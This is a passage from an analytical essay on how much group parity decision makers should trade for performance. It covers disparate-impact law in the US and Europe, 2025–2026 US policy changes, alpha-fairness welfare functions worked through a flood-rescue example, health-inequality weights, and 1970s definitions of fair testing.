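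The recommendation failed. The Justice Department had challenged the scoring as intentional racial discrimination. The Labor Department worried about how unadjusted scores would affect minority applicants, and proposed to suspend the test for two years while it ran new studies. Before the department issued a final directive, Congress passed the 1991 Act, which forbids adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

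The statute that strengthened disparate-impact claims therefore also banned the way of avoiding them that loses the least performance. An employer may still narrow its gap by changing what it tests, but, as in the hiring example, that usually loses more performance for each point the gap narrows.

### *Ricci* and the timing of a change

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city had eight posts to fill, and the ten highest scorers were all white. It feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued the city.

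In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that an employer may not discard test results because of their racial pattern unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no strong evidence that it had refused an equally valid alternative.

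The Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Once people have studied for the test and taken it, they have a reasonable complaint if the employer changes the rules because of who passed. An employer that wants a smaller gap between groups should therefore compare possible tests before using one. This is sensible ethically too, although it is hard to know how large the gap will be until people have taken the test.

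### Proportionality and cost in Europe

European courts weigh the employer's interests more openly. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The leading case is *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), about a German department store that restricted part-time workers' access to its pension scheme. Most of these workers were women. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers avoided working late afternoons and Saturdays. The European Court of Justice held that such a policy must meet a real business need and be suitable and necessary for meeting it.

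The British Equality Act 2010 similarly allows such a rule only if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), a legal adviser nearing retirement could not reach the top pay grade because it now required a law degree, which he had no time to finish. The Supreme Court said that judges must weigh a requirement's effect on the disadvantaged group against its importance to the employer. An employer can therefore lose even if no alternative would serve it equally well, because the harm may be out of proportion to the benefit. This test comes closer than the American one to setting an exchange rate between harm and benefit, although judges apply it case by case and put no number on it.

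In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the European Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely on the ground that ending it would cost more. The case concerned Irish civil servants, nearly all of them women, who had shared a job and dropped to a lower point on the pay scale when they returned to full-time work.

British courts have refined this doctrine. In *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020), a probation officer complained that slower pay progression favoured older colleagues who had already reached the top of the scale. The Court of Appeal confirmed that saving money is not in itself a legitimate aim. But it held that an employer has a legitimate aim when it must cut spending to live within its means, and it ruled against the officer.

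The Court's distinction resembles the one between private gain and staying open, but it is hard to apply because most business aims are ultimately financial. A bank that says "parity would cost us 1.9% of profit" has offered no justification. A court will probably accept the aim of avoiding bad loans, though these matter to the bank mainly because they cost money. Under the doctrine, the firm must at least explain what the money is for, and a judge can then ask whether a smaller gap between groups would have served the same purpose.

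### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. Through it, he directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include such liability (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so its effect has depended on how each agency responded.

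The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has gone furthest. Its final rule, which was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July, removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The earlier wording, which dates from 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*), rested on evidence that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. It is uncertain whether courts will accept the Bureau's new reading. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports a second lawsuit against it in October.

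The main federal rule on disparate impact in housing was still in place in early autumn. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) explains that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate-impact regulations, arguing that courts should decide such questions. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* describes the proposal as still pending. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that even if HUD adopts it, *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court decision that recognised disparate impact in housing, will still bind lower courts. A mortgage lender could thus be free of such claims under the CFPB's credit rule and still face them under housing law for the same loans.

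In employment, the change began with a legal opinion. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The office, which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race in order to avoid lawsuits. It would save the statute by reading it narrowly:

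- An employer needs only a rational business reason for a practice, not a strong one.
- A worker must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- The worker must also prove that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The concern about incentives is serious. Vendors that build the four-fifths rule into their software are doing roughly what the office fears, and so was New Haven. But the remedy would leave little of *Griggs*. The office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related, and the Supreme Court struck down nearly the same requirements in 1971. The third condition also sets the exchange rate at zero, so an employer would never have to give up anything to narrow a gap, however small the loss or large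 the gap.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the basic question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires, and that hiring software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. The older approach is better when nobody has checked the tool. A large gap between groups is a good reason to look for a fault, even though it does not prove there is one.

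Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The agency has acted on it, though. On 30 June it rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, and by October it had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

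Several states have moved the other way. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* counts four that have recently written disparate-impact liability or the 1978 Uniform Guidelines into their own law. California did both, effective October 2025, so the Guidelines would still apply there even if every federal agency abandoned them. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026) reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment, and the fair-housing group NFHA (2026) welcomed the announcement.

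The states also disagree about automated decisions, so a hiring model with a parity gap could be unlawful in Illinois but lawful in Texas. The National Law Review contrasts two laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. In Illinois, an employer breaks the law by using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, while in Texas a developer or user of AI breaks the law only by intending to discriminate.

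### A firm that chooses partial parity by itself

An American firm that wants to close part of a racial gap may now be accused of intentional discrimination if it acts, and a private plaintiff or a state may sue it for ignoring a less discriminatory alternative if it doesn't. The National Law Review reports that federal agencies still expect employers to keep workforce data and now use the data to look for intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to test for unintentional bias at all.

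The size of the second risk depends on the method. Separate cut-offs by race or sex on a hiring test have been unlawful since 1991, and the recent changes don't affect that. Lenders once had more freedom, because they could set up special-purpose credit programmes for groups that had trouble getting loans. The new credit rule bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected traits in these programmes, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. If the groups in the worked example are racial, the cheapest option, a lower cut-off for group b, is now largely unavailable to such a lender.

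Changing the test or the model is safer but still carries risk. *Ricci* leaves room for an employer to consider fairness at the design stage. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts adopt that view, the employer in the hiring example could lawfully choose equal weights because they are simpler, but not because they would lead it to hire more people from group b.

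The firm can most easily defend changes that it can justify without mentioning the gap. It can drop a requirement that predicts nothing, audit records that wrongly list repaid loans as defaults, or collect better information about applicants it knows little about. These steps are lawful almost anywhere, and they can raise profit while they narrow the gap. But they cannot close a gap that remains when the records are accurate and the predictions are good.

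A company can more easily pay to close that remaining gap when the groups are not legally protected. A lender may generally set a lower cut-off for first-time borrowers or people from poor districts, provided the category is not a disguise for race. A British employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified rival, which changes selection rates a little, but it cannot legally give the group a lower pass mark.

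The federal retreat also affects firms that are willing to accept a modest loss. When every lender faced the same liability, each could expect its rivals to bear similar costs. Now a lender that narrows its gap voluntarily may have to do so alone, and if its margins are thin, how much parity it can afford will depend partly on how many competitors do the same.

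## Can a theory of welfare say how much parity is enough?

The four-fifths rule sets the permitted gap first, and the consequences follow from it. Some economists and computer scientists would start from the consequences instead. They would give up parity as a goal in itself and choose a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by combining everyone's well-being. The best decision rule is then the one that scores highest, and the right gap is whatever gap that rule leaves. If this works, it determines how much parity is enough, which the philosophical arguments about the flood did not.

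### Alpha fairness

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, work with a family of such functions called alpha fairness, which engineers also use to share capacity on telecommunications networks. If uᵢ is the well-being of person i, the score of an outcome is

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

The number α can be zero or more, and a higher α favours the worse off more strongly. At α = 0 the formula is the plain utilitarian sum. At α = 1 it is called proportional fairness, or the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived from axioms in 1950. As α approaches infinity, only the worst-off person counts, which is the maximin rule associated with Rawls.

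A small gain to someone whose welfare is u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. If Ann is half as well off as Bob, a small gain to Ann counts the same as an equal gain to Bob at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1, four times as much at α = 2 and about a thousand times as much at α = 10.

### A stopping point for the flood

In the flood, each of 100 flights can save five people in the city or one in the suburbs, and 1,000 people are stranded in each place. Suppose the rescue service applies alpha fairness to each group's chance of rescue. Every flight it moves to the suburbs gives up five rescues for one, so it should stop when one suburban rescue carries five times the weight of a city rescue. That happens when

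(city chance / suburban chance)^α = 5.

| α | Flights (city, suburbs) | Total saved | Chance of rescue (city, suburbs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0 | 500 | 50%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 83, 17 | 433 | 42%, 1.7% |
| 1 | 50, 50 | 300 | 25%, 5% |
| 2 | 31, 69 | 224 | 15%, 6.9% |
| 10 | 19, 81 | 176 | 9.5%, 8.1% |
| Infinity | 17, 83 | 167 | 8.3%, 8.3% |

The row for 0.5 gives the same chances as the lottery in which everyone a flight could save gets a ticket. The earlier compromise, with 28 flights to the suburbs, corresponds to an α of about 0.6.

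The linear penalty that worked for the lender can't produce any of the middle rows. Closing the gap by one percentage point always loses 6.7 lives, so the best rule jumps from one extreme to the other once the penalty per point exceeds 6.7 lives. The penalty gives a suburban rescue the same extra weight however many have already taken place. Alpha fairness reduces that weight as the suburbs' chance improves, so its best rule can fall between the extremes.

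### Chances or outcomes?

The table's results depend on treating a chance of rescue as the good to be shared out. If the service instead applies the formula to the final outcomes, where each person is either alive or dead, every survivor adds the same amount to the score, so the total depends only on how many people survive. The service then sends every drone to the city, whatever the value of α.

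This matters because one of the main arguments for such formulas is about outcomes. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, borrow Rawls's thought experiment of choosing rules without knowing who one will be. They ask which model a person would choose if they were equally likely to be any of its decision subjects and disliked risk. Their measure is that person's expected utility, and it ranks outcomes as alpha fairness does for α between 0 and 1. (They define their own α the other way round, so that 1 means indifference to risk.)

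They illustrate it with models that hand out benefits to five people. Model A gives everyone 0.8. Model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Someone who cared only about equality would choose A, although four of the five do better under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. Behind the veil, D is the better choice. But if a third model gave everyone 1, which is D's average, a risk-averse person would prefer it to D.

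In the flood, a person behind the veil simply wants the best chance of living, so they would send every drone to the city, as in Taurek's argument about the Coast Guard ship. Dislike of risk makes no difference because there are only two outcomes. So the veil supports the top row of the table, and anyone who prefers a middle row has to believe that a fair chance is valuable in itself. That is close to Broome's view of fairness. Welfare economics can express this belief in a formula, but the reason for holding it comes from elsewhere. (Rawls himself thought that people behind the veil would look to the worst-off position and not to the average.)

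The service also has to decide whether to add up groups or people. This choice makes no difference in the table because the two groups are the same size. Suppose instead that only 100 people are stranded in the suburbs and α is 1. If every person counts equally, 91 flights go to the city and 9 to the suburbs, which saves 464 people and gives city residents a 45% chance of being saved and suburban residents a 9% chance. If each group counts as one unit, the flights split evenly, only 300 people survive, and suburban residents have twice the chance that city residents have. The second result seems hard to justify, so the formula should add up people. But then it no longer refers to groups, and parity between them matters only as far as it reflects what happens to individuals.

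Requiring a minimum level of welfare can also fail to close the gap between groups. Heidari and colleagues tested such a minimum in a model that predicted crime rates in US communities. As they raised it, the gap between mainly white and other neighbourhoods first shrank and then grew back, because the model met the higher minimum by raising everyone's prediction by about the same amount. On the COMPAS data, the gap between racial groups eventually vanished, but only because almost everyone got the favourable prediction. A college or hospital with a fixed number of places could not raise everyone's outcome or accept almost everyone.

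### When welfare leads to parity, and when it doesn't

Chen and colleagues use alpha fairness to ask when demographic parity is the best policy for the people being selected. In their model, each applicant has a baseline level of well-being, and selection adds a benefit that varies from person to person. The disadvantaged group has a lower baseline and makes up a third of the population. The decision maker can select only a fixed share of applicants, and takes those whose selection raises the alpha fairness score the most. The researchers compare three scenarios.

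| Scenario | Benefit to advantaged group | Benefit to disadvantaged group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1 | Job interviews that are less likely to lead to a job |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | University places for talented but poor applicants |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | Mortgages that end in eviction for some borrowers |

In the first scenario, with 60% of all applicants selected, alpha fairness produces parity when α is 0.833. At that point, the last person selected from the advantaged group gains 0.9 and the last from the disadvantaged group gains 0.52, so a utilitarian would select more of the advantaged group. If their baseline well-being is 1 and 0.5 respectively, selection raises the advantaged person's well-being by 90% and the disadvantaged person's by 104%. Proportional fairness compares percentage gains, so it favours the disadvantaged person and would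 select 67% of the disadvantaged group and 57% of the advantaged group.

Chen and colleagues find that proportional fairness, the most widely used version of the formula, typically requires more than parity, with a higher selection rate for the disadvantaged group. They conclude that parity is a rather modest degree of fairness. Maximizing the plain utilitarian sum can also go beyond parity. In the second scenario, with places for only a quarter of applicants, it selects about 33% of the disadvantaged group and 21% of the other, because some disadvantaged applicants have the most to gain. Enforcing parity there would take places away from the disadvantaged group.

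In the third scenario, by contrast, selection harms a third of the disadvantaged group, and alpha fairness never selects anyone whom selection would harm. If 80% of all applicants are to get a mortgage, parity means lending to 80% of the disadvantaged group, including some who will be worse off for it. No value of α produces that result, because the disadvantaged group's rate always stays below 67% and the advantaged group's rate above 87%. Liu and colleagues reached a similar result for credit scores, but the welfare function covers helpful and harmful selection with one principle.

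The finding that fairness often requires more than parity depends on where the scale of well-being starts. The formula works only with positive numbers, and Chen and colleagues suggest shifting the whole scale upwards if some are negative, but this can change the answer. Adding 1 to every figure in the example means that selection takes the first person from 2 to 2.9, a gain of 45%, and the second from 1.5 to 2.02, a gain of 35%. Proportional fairness now favours the advantaged applicant, although neither person's life has changed. The formula therefore needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Chance of rescue and income both have one, but it is much less clear what zero well-being would be for someone refused a job interview.

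The model also leaves out the lender or employer, but a welfare function can include profit by counting the well-being of the people who receive it. If well-being is proportional to income and α is 1, a dollar lost by a shareholder who makes $200,000 a year counts a tenth as much as a dollar gained by a borrower who makes $20,000. This gives some support to the view that private gain deserves a small weight against parity, and suggests how small that weight might be.

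### Smaller gaps that help nobody

A decision maker who judges rules only by their parity gap must prefer approving 30% of both groups to approving 50% of one and 37.5% of the other, even though this leaves both groups worse off. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that standard methods can produce a similar result. They gradually tightened a fairness constraint on a support vector machine, a model that uses a straight boundary to separate people to approve from people to refuse. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members approved.

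Once the parity constraint affects the model at all, tightening it always worsens the model's fit to its data. Sometimes this changes no decisions, and sometimes it leaves both groups with fewer approvals, as it did at several points in a test on US census records. A policy of always choosing the "fairer" model therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option, society should too.

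Their result depends partly on their method, which limits how strongly group membership is associated with distance from the boundary. This is easier to compute than the gap in approval rates but is only a proxy for it. In the worked lending example, where each group has its own cut-off, the most profitable way to narrow the gap always raises group b's approval rate, so the two groups never both end up worse off. But the definition of parity allows changes that hurt both groups, and many lenders cannot use separate cut-offs.

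Alpha fairness does rule out levelling down wherever approval benefits people, because the score falls if some people lose and nobody gains. This covers most cases, but the formula can fail when some people cannot be helped. Suppose again that the drones cannot reach the suburbs. If α is below 1, the score is highest when all the drones go to the city, which is the right choice. If α is 1 or more, the suburbs' zero chance makes the total score minus infinity wherever the drones go, so saving 500 people scores the same as saving none. The service would have to leave out the people it cannot help before applying the formula.

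Hu and Chen also work in the other direction, showing that for any set of decisions, there are weights on individuals that would make those decisions best for society. The less a selected person gains, the larger the weight needed to justify selecting them. In the flood, any division between the two extremes implies that one further suburban rescue is worth five city rescues. A service that finds this ratio unacceptable should send every drone to the city.

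### Inequality aversion in health policy

Health economists have gone furthest in quantifying these ideas. They usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in full health. In England, people in the most deprived fifth of areas can expect almost 12 fewer QALYs over a lifetime than people in the least deprived fifth, according to *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019).

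A standard analysis of a new treatment adds up the QALYs it would produce. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis works out how many go to each social group, then subtracts the health each group loses because the money is no longer available for other care. Analysts can report this distribution alone or combine the groups' results using a social welfare function. The most common choice is the economist Anthony Atkinson's function, which ranks outcomes exactly as alpha fairness does, with its inequality-aversion parameter, ε, equal to α.

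Atkinson's version measures a distribution by its equally distributed equivalent, the level of health that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. In the flood, with ε at 1, chances of 25% in the city and 5% in the suburbs are as good as 11.2% for everyone. The average chance is 15%, so the inequality is as bad as lowering everyone's chance by 3.8 percentage points.

In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) estimated ε from 244 people's answers to an online survey of the public. They told respondents that the richest fifth could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62, then offered seven choices between two programmes. Programme A always gave the rich seven more years and the poor three. Programme B gave the rich three more years and the poor eight in the first choice, then fewer in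 each later one. The point at which someone switched from B to A indicated their value of ε.

The median was 10.95, the value for someone who thinks half a year more for the poorest fifth is as good as four years more for the richest. At that value, a small gain to the poorest fifth counts (74/62)^10.95, or about seven, times as much as the same gain to the richest.

Such a weight can reverse a decision. Robson and colleagues applied it to two ways of spending the same budget on reminders for bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone would produce 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, and targeting poorer areas would produce 3,850. When ε is above 8, the targeted reminders rank higher.

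Respondents' views varied widely around the median. About half gave extra weight to the poor without ignoring the rich. Another 27% cared so much about equality that they would accept a worse result for the poor to get it, while 16% favoured the rich. Just 3% wanted only to maximise total health.

Estimates from elsewhere vary too. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* reports a median parameter of 9.1, and *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* reports 12.12. Both give the poorest or most vulnerable fifth a weight of about seven. The *Equity-Adjusted Net Health Benefit Tool*, an online calculator based on a Dutch survey, uses 5.36, which implies a weight of 2.6. An earlier English study, which interviewed people face to face, found 28.9. Robson and colleagues suggest that people may have given more egalitarian answers to an interviewer than they would online.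 A review by Boujaoude, Devlin and colleagues (2026) lists the validity and representativeness of the answers among the field's unsolved problems.

Even with ε fixed, the weights depend on how one measures health. Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026), in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, set ε at 10 and compared measures for England. The most deprived fifth gets a weight of 4.8 with quality-adjusted life expectancy and 21.7 with years in self-reported good health. The second measure counts any year in less than good health as zero, which makes the gap between groups look larger, and raising the ratio to the tenth power magnifies the difference.

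These weights would change few decisions about treatments. *The Inequality-Adjusted Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* (2026) tests low, medium and high aversion to inequality on hypothetical treatments for 1,336 diseases in England, and calculates how much each level would change the maximum the health service should pay for a QALY. With medium aversion, the limit rises by at least 10% for about a tenth of the diseases and falls by at least 10% for only two. Even with high aversion, it rarely changes by more than 30%. Most diseases affect both rich and poor people to some extent, and the care that a new treatment displaces would also have helped both, so much of the weighting cancels out.

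### What officials do with it

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether treatments are worth their price for the health service in England, accepts only the first half of this method. NICE's *Support document* (2025) explains how companies should show the health gained and lost in each fifth of the population, ranked by deprivation, but forbids them to apply inequality-aversion weights. Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025) quotes NICE's technical team as saying that the evidence for such weights isn't robust enough.

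Committees may instead relax the usual limit on cost if they judge the effect on inequality substantial. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, committees had published their views on only two submissions since the new guidance. One committee accepted that pembrolizumab for cervical cancer, which is more common in deprived groups, could reduce health inequality, and said it could consider this when deciding how much to pay. Another found that zanidatamab, for cancer of the bile ducts and gallbladder, would make a negligible difference.

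NICE's caution about the numbers is reasonable, given how much they vary. But a committee that pays more for a treatment because it reduces inequality is still applying a weight, and people outside the committee can't tell what it is. *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results* proposes that analysts instead report the lowest value of ε at which the fairer option is preferred, and leave readers to decide whether their own concern for inequality is that strong.

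The same can be done for the flood. If the service considers only three options, sending every drone to the city is best when α is below about 0.48, an even split is best when α is between 0.48 and 2, and equal chances are best when α is above 2. Two officials who favour values of 0.7 and 1.5 can therefore agree on the even split without agreeing on α.

### What the formula leaves to judgement

The theory replaces a judgement about how large a gap is acceptable with one about how much extra weight the worse off should get. The choice of weight greatly affects the result. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 reduces the number saved in the flood from 433 to 224. Surveys can show what weight the public favours, but the median response doesn't prove that the weight is right.

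A value found in one setting also cannot safely be used in another. If the rescue service used the English figure of 10.95, it would save 175 people when it could have saved 500. The survey's respondents never agreed to let 325 more people drown to bring two groups' chances of rescue close together. They were comparing groups whose healthy lives differed by about a fifth.

In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) examine consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, and ask the more basic question of whether anyone can measure well-being in a way that allows fair comparisons between people. They conclude that any choice of what to value is "inherently contested and political". The shifting baselines and health measures above support this conclusion, which is a good reason to test a result against several measures. It does little to justify going back to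 parity, which avoids the comparison only by assuming that selection is worth the same to everyone.

Card and Smith are just as critical of parity. They object that parity and similar criteria cover only the people being decided about and only the immediate result, and treat one statistic as all that matters. Wider access to loans might transform a neighbourhood or lead to widespread defaults, and the approval rate would be the same in both cases. The model used by Chen and colleagues doesn't treat one statistic as all that matters, but it still counts only the applicants and only what selection itself does for them. A fuller welfare function could include later effects and effects on other people, if someone could predict them.

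Some claims of justice may not be about welfare. Suppose two groups are equally poor, one because a bank cheated it for decades and the other because a local industry declined. Alpha fairness gives them equal weight, but the bank owes the first group something it doesn't owe the second. Similarly, if a restaurant turns away Black diners to please its white customers, a welfare function counts the customers' pleasure as a benefit to be weighed against the harm, when it should not count at all. Card and Smith explain that theories based on duties can be written as limits on what a decision maker may do. A bank could accept limits that require it to repay what it owes and forbid it to exclude anyone for their race, then use a welfare function to choose among the remaining policies.

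Used that way, the formula helps even without a correct value for α. To apply it, a decision maker has to estimate how selection affects people, so a lender can see when closing a gap would push borrowers into default and when it would extend credit to those with the most to gain. The formula also exposes inconsistency. An authority that splits its drones evenly in the flood is acting on an α of 1. If it also requires equal survival rates from its ambulance service, although each city trip saves twice as many people as a suburban one, it is acting there as though α were infinite, and residents could fairly ask why the two policies differ.

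## How can practitioners make the choice explicit?

A decision maker who never discusses parity still sets an exchange rate for it. If the lender in the worked example approves everyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying and ignores the resulting gap, its exchange rate is zero, because it gives up no profit to narrow the gap. If it enforces full parity as a fixed rule, its exchange rate is unlimited, because it would close the last percentage point of the gap whether that cost $5,600 or its whole profit. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, argue that people who skip such questions still answer them implicitly.

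Researchers who designed tests for schools and employers reached much the same view in the 1970s.

### Four definitions of a fair test

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American psychologists tried to define mathematically when a test was unfair to Black applicants. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, recount how the definitions multiplied until Richard Darlington compared four of them in 1971. He restated each as a limit on the correlation between test scores and group membership. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they go together perfectly.)

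Suppose college grades have a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. The table shows how strongly each definition allows test scores to correlate with group membership.

| A test is fair if | Correlation allowed | Closest modern criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The same score predicts the same grades in every group | 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| Each group gets places in proportion to how many of its members would succeed | 0.2 | None in common use |
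| Students who earn the same grades have similar scores, whatever their group | 0.1 | Separation |
| Scores are unrelated to group membership | 0 | Demographic parity |

If the groups earned equal grades on average, all four definitions would agree. With a perfect test, only the first three would agree, because the scores would reproduce the groups' difference in grades and so violate parity.

Darlington concluded that psychologists should ask whether a test was "culturally optimal" rather than whether it was "culturally fair". Su (1976), in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, quotes him as dividing that question into a subjective policy decision about how to balance performance against cultural factors and a factual question, which psychologists can study, about how well a given test achieves the chosen balance.

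### Stating the special value of selecting someone

In *Bias in Selection*, Cole explains Darlington's procedure. A college first decides whether there is any special value in admitting members of the minority group. If there is, it states that value as a number, k, in units of performance. A minority applicant with a predicted grade average of Y is then as desirable as a majority applicant with Y + k. The college subtracts k from every majority applicant's prediction and admits the applicants with the highest scores. If k is zero, it admits those with the best predicted grades.

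In an invented example, ten majority applicants and five minority applicants compete for six places. On the American four-point scale, the majority applicants have predicted grade averages of 3.6, 3.5, 3.4, 3.3, 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4. The minority applicants have predicted averages of 3.0, 2.9, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3.

| Value of k | Majority admitted | Minority admitted | Average predicted grade |
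|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 6 (60%) | 0 (0%) | 3.35 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 (50%) | 1 (20%) | 3.33 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 4 (40%) | 2 (40%) | 3.28 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 3 (30%) | 3 (60%) | 3.18 |

A college willing to give up at most 0.2 grade points to admit a minority student in place of a majority student should accept a gap of 30 percentage points, while one willing to give up 0.4 should have full parity.

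The last row shows that k measures something slightly different from a concern for parity. A college with a k of 0.7 values each additional minority student, so it keeps admitting more of them after the two rates are equal. The lender's penalty, λ, applies to the gap, so it gives the lender no reason to do more once the gap is zero. A college should know whether it values additional minority students or equal rates, because the two lead to different decisions once minority applicants' predicted grades improve.

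### A value for every kind of mistake

Darlington's k is a single number. Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su proposed a fuller method in 1975. *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection* (Petersen, 1976) credits it to them and to Petersen's own earlier work. For each group, the decision maker states the utility of four outcomes: accepting or rejecting someone who would succeed, and accepting or rejecting someone who would fail. A computer then finds the cut-offs that produce the highest total utility.

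In one version that Su tested, rejecting an applicant who would succeed counts as a loss of 1 unit in either group. Accepting one who would fail counts as a loss of 1 unit in the majority group but only 0.5 in the minority group. Compared with rejection, accepting an applicant whose chance of success is p is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 in the majority group and p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5 in the minority group. A majority applicant with a 70% chance of success and a minority applicant with a 60% chance are therefore equally desirable, because accepting either is worth 0.4.

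The size of this preference depends on how scarce the places are. If there is room for everyone worth admitting, the cut-off is 50% for the majority and 33% for the minority, a difference of 17 points. If competition raises the majority cut-off to 90%, the minority cut-off is 87%, a difference of only 3 points. A committee that agrees on the weights should therefore check the cut-offs they produce before adopting the weights.

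Su argues that people can judge a procedure's fairness from its utilities. Someone who agrees with the utilities will consider the procedure fair, and someone who doesn't can say exactly which number is wrong. Rules without stated values can also work against their users' aims. Su reports that Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick found this problem in two popular definitions of a fair test, including Cole's, which requires equal chances for applicants who would succeed. Where a minority does better than the majority, as Japanese and Chinese Americans did, both definitions lower the cut-off for the majority. Demographic parity also always helps whichever group has the lower rate. A college that wants to help a particular group for a particular reason should say so instead of relying on parity.

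The argument for stating utilities is sound, but Su's comparison of methods is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Su tested the stated-utility method against five rivals in 81 invented situations, and its expected loss was always the lowest. In one case, a training programme with 2,500 applicants would save more than $1 million by using it instead of Cole's rule. But a procedure designed to minimise a stated loss will always do best when judged by that loss. The comparison shows how much it matters to choose the right utilities, but it doesn't show that Su chose the right ones.

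### Working backwards from decisions

The same mathematics lets an outsider estimate the weights behind past decisions. Su tried this with 1970 applications to the City University of New York. The university had promised every high-school graduate a place at one of its colleges, but its four-year colleges had more applicants than places.

Su estimated the cut-offs for women and men from each of twelve high schools, and each group's chance of earning a passing average at its cut-off. In ten of the schools, a woman at the cut-off was more likely to pass than a man at his, which suggests the university was stricter with women. In the other two, she was less likely to pass, and in one of them her chance was a third of his. Su doubted that any admissions office would deliberately value men and women so differently from one school to the next.

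The comparison by race was more consistent. Su had no record of individual applicants' race, and so compared high schools where under 10% of students were white with those where over 90% were. At all four colleges, applicants at the cut-off from the schools with under 10% white students were 49% to 78% as likely to pass as those from the schools with over 90%.

These estimates are rough. Su did not know which information the university had used, and acknowledged that the reconstructed procedures might be hypothetical. Some groups had only 20 or 30 applicants, so part of the inconsistency between schools is probably noise. But an organisation can run the same check on its own decisions with far better information, and a large unexplained difference between two of its offices is worth investigating.

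### Why the debate faded

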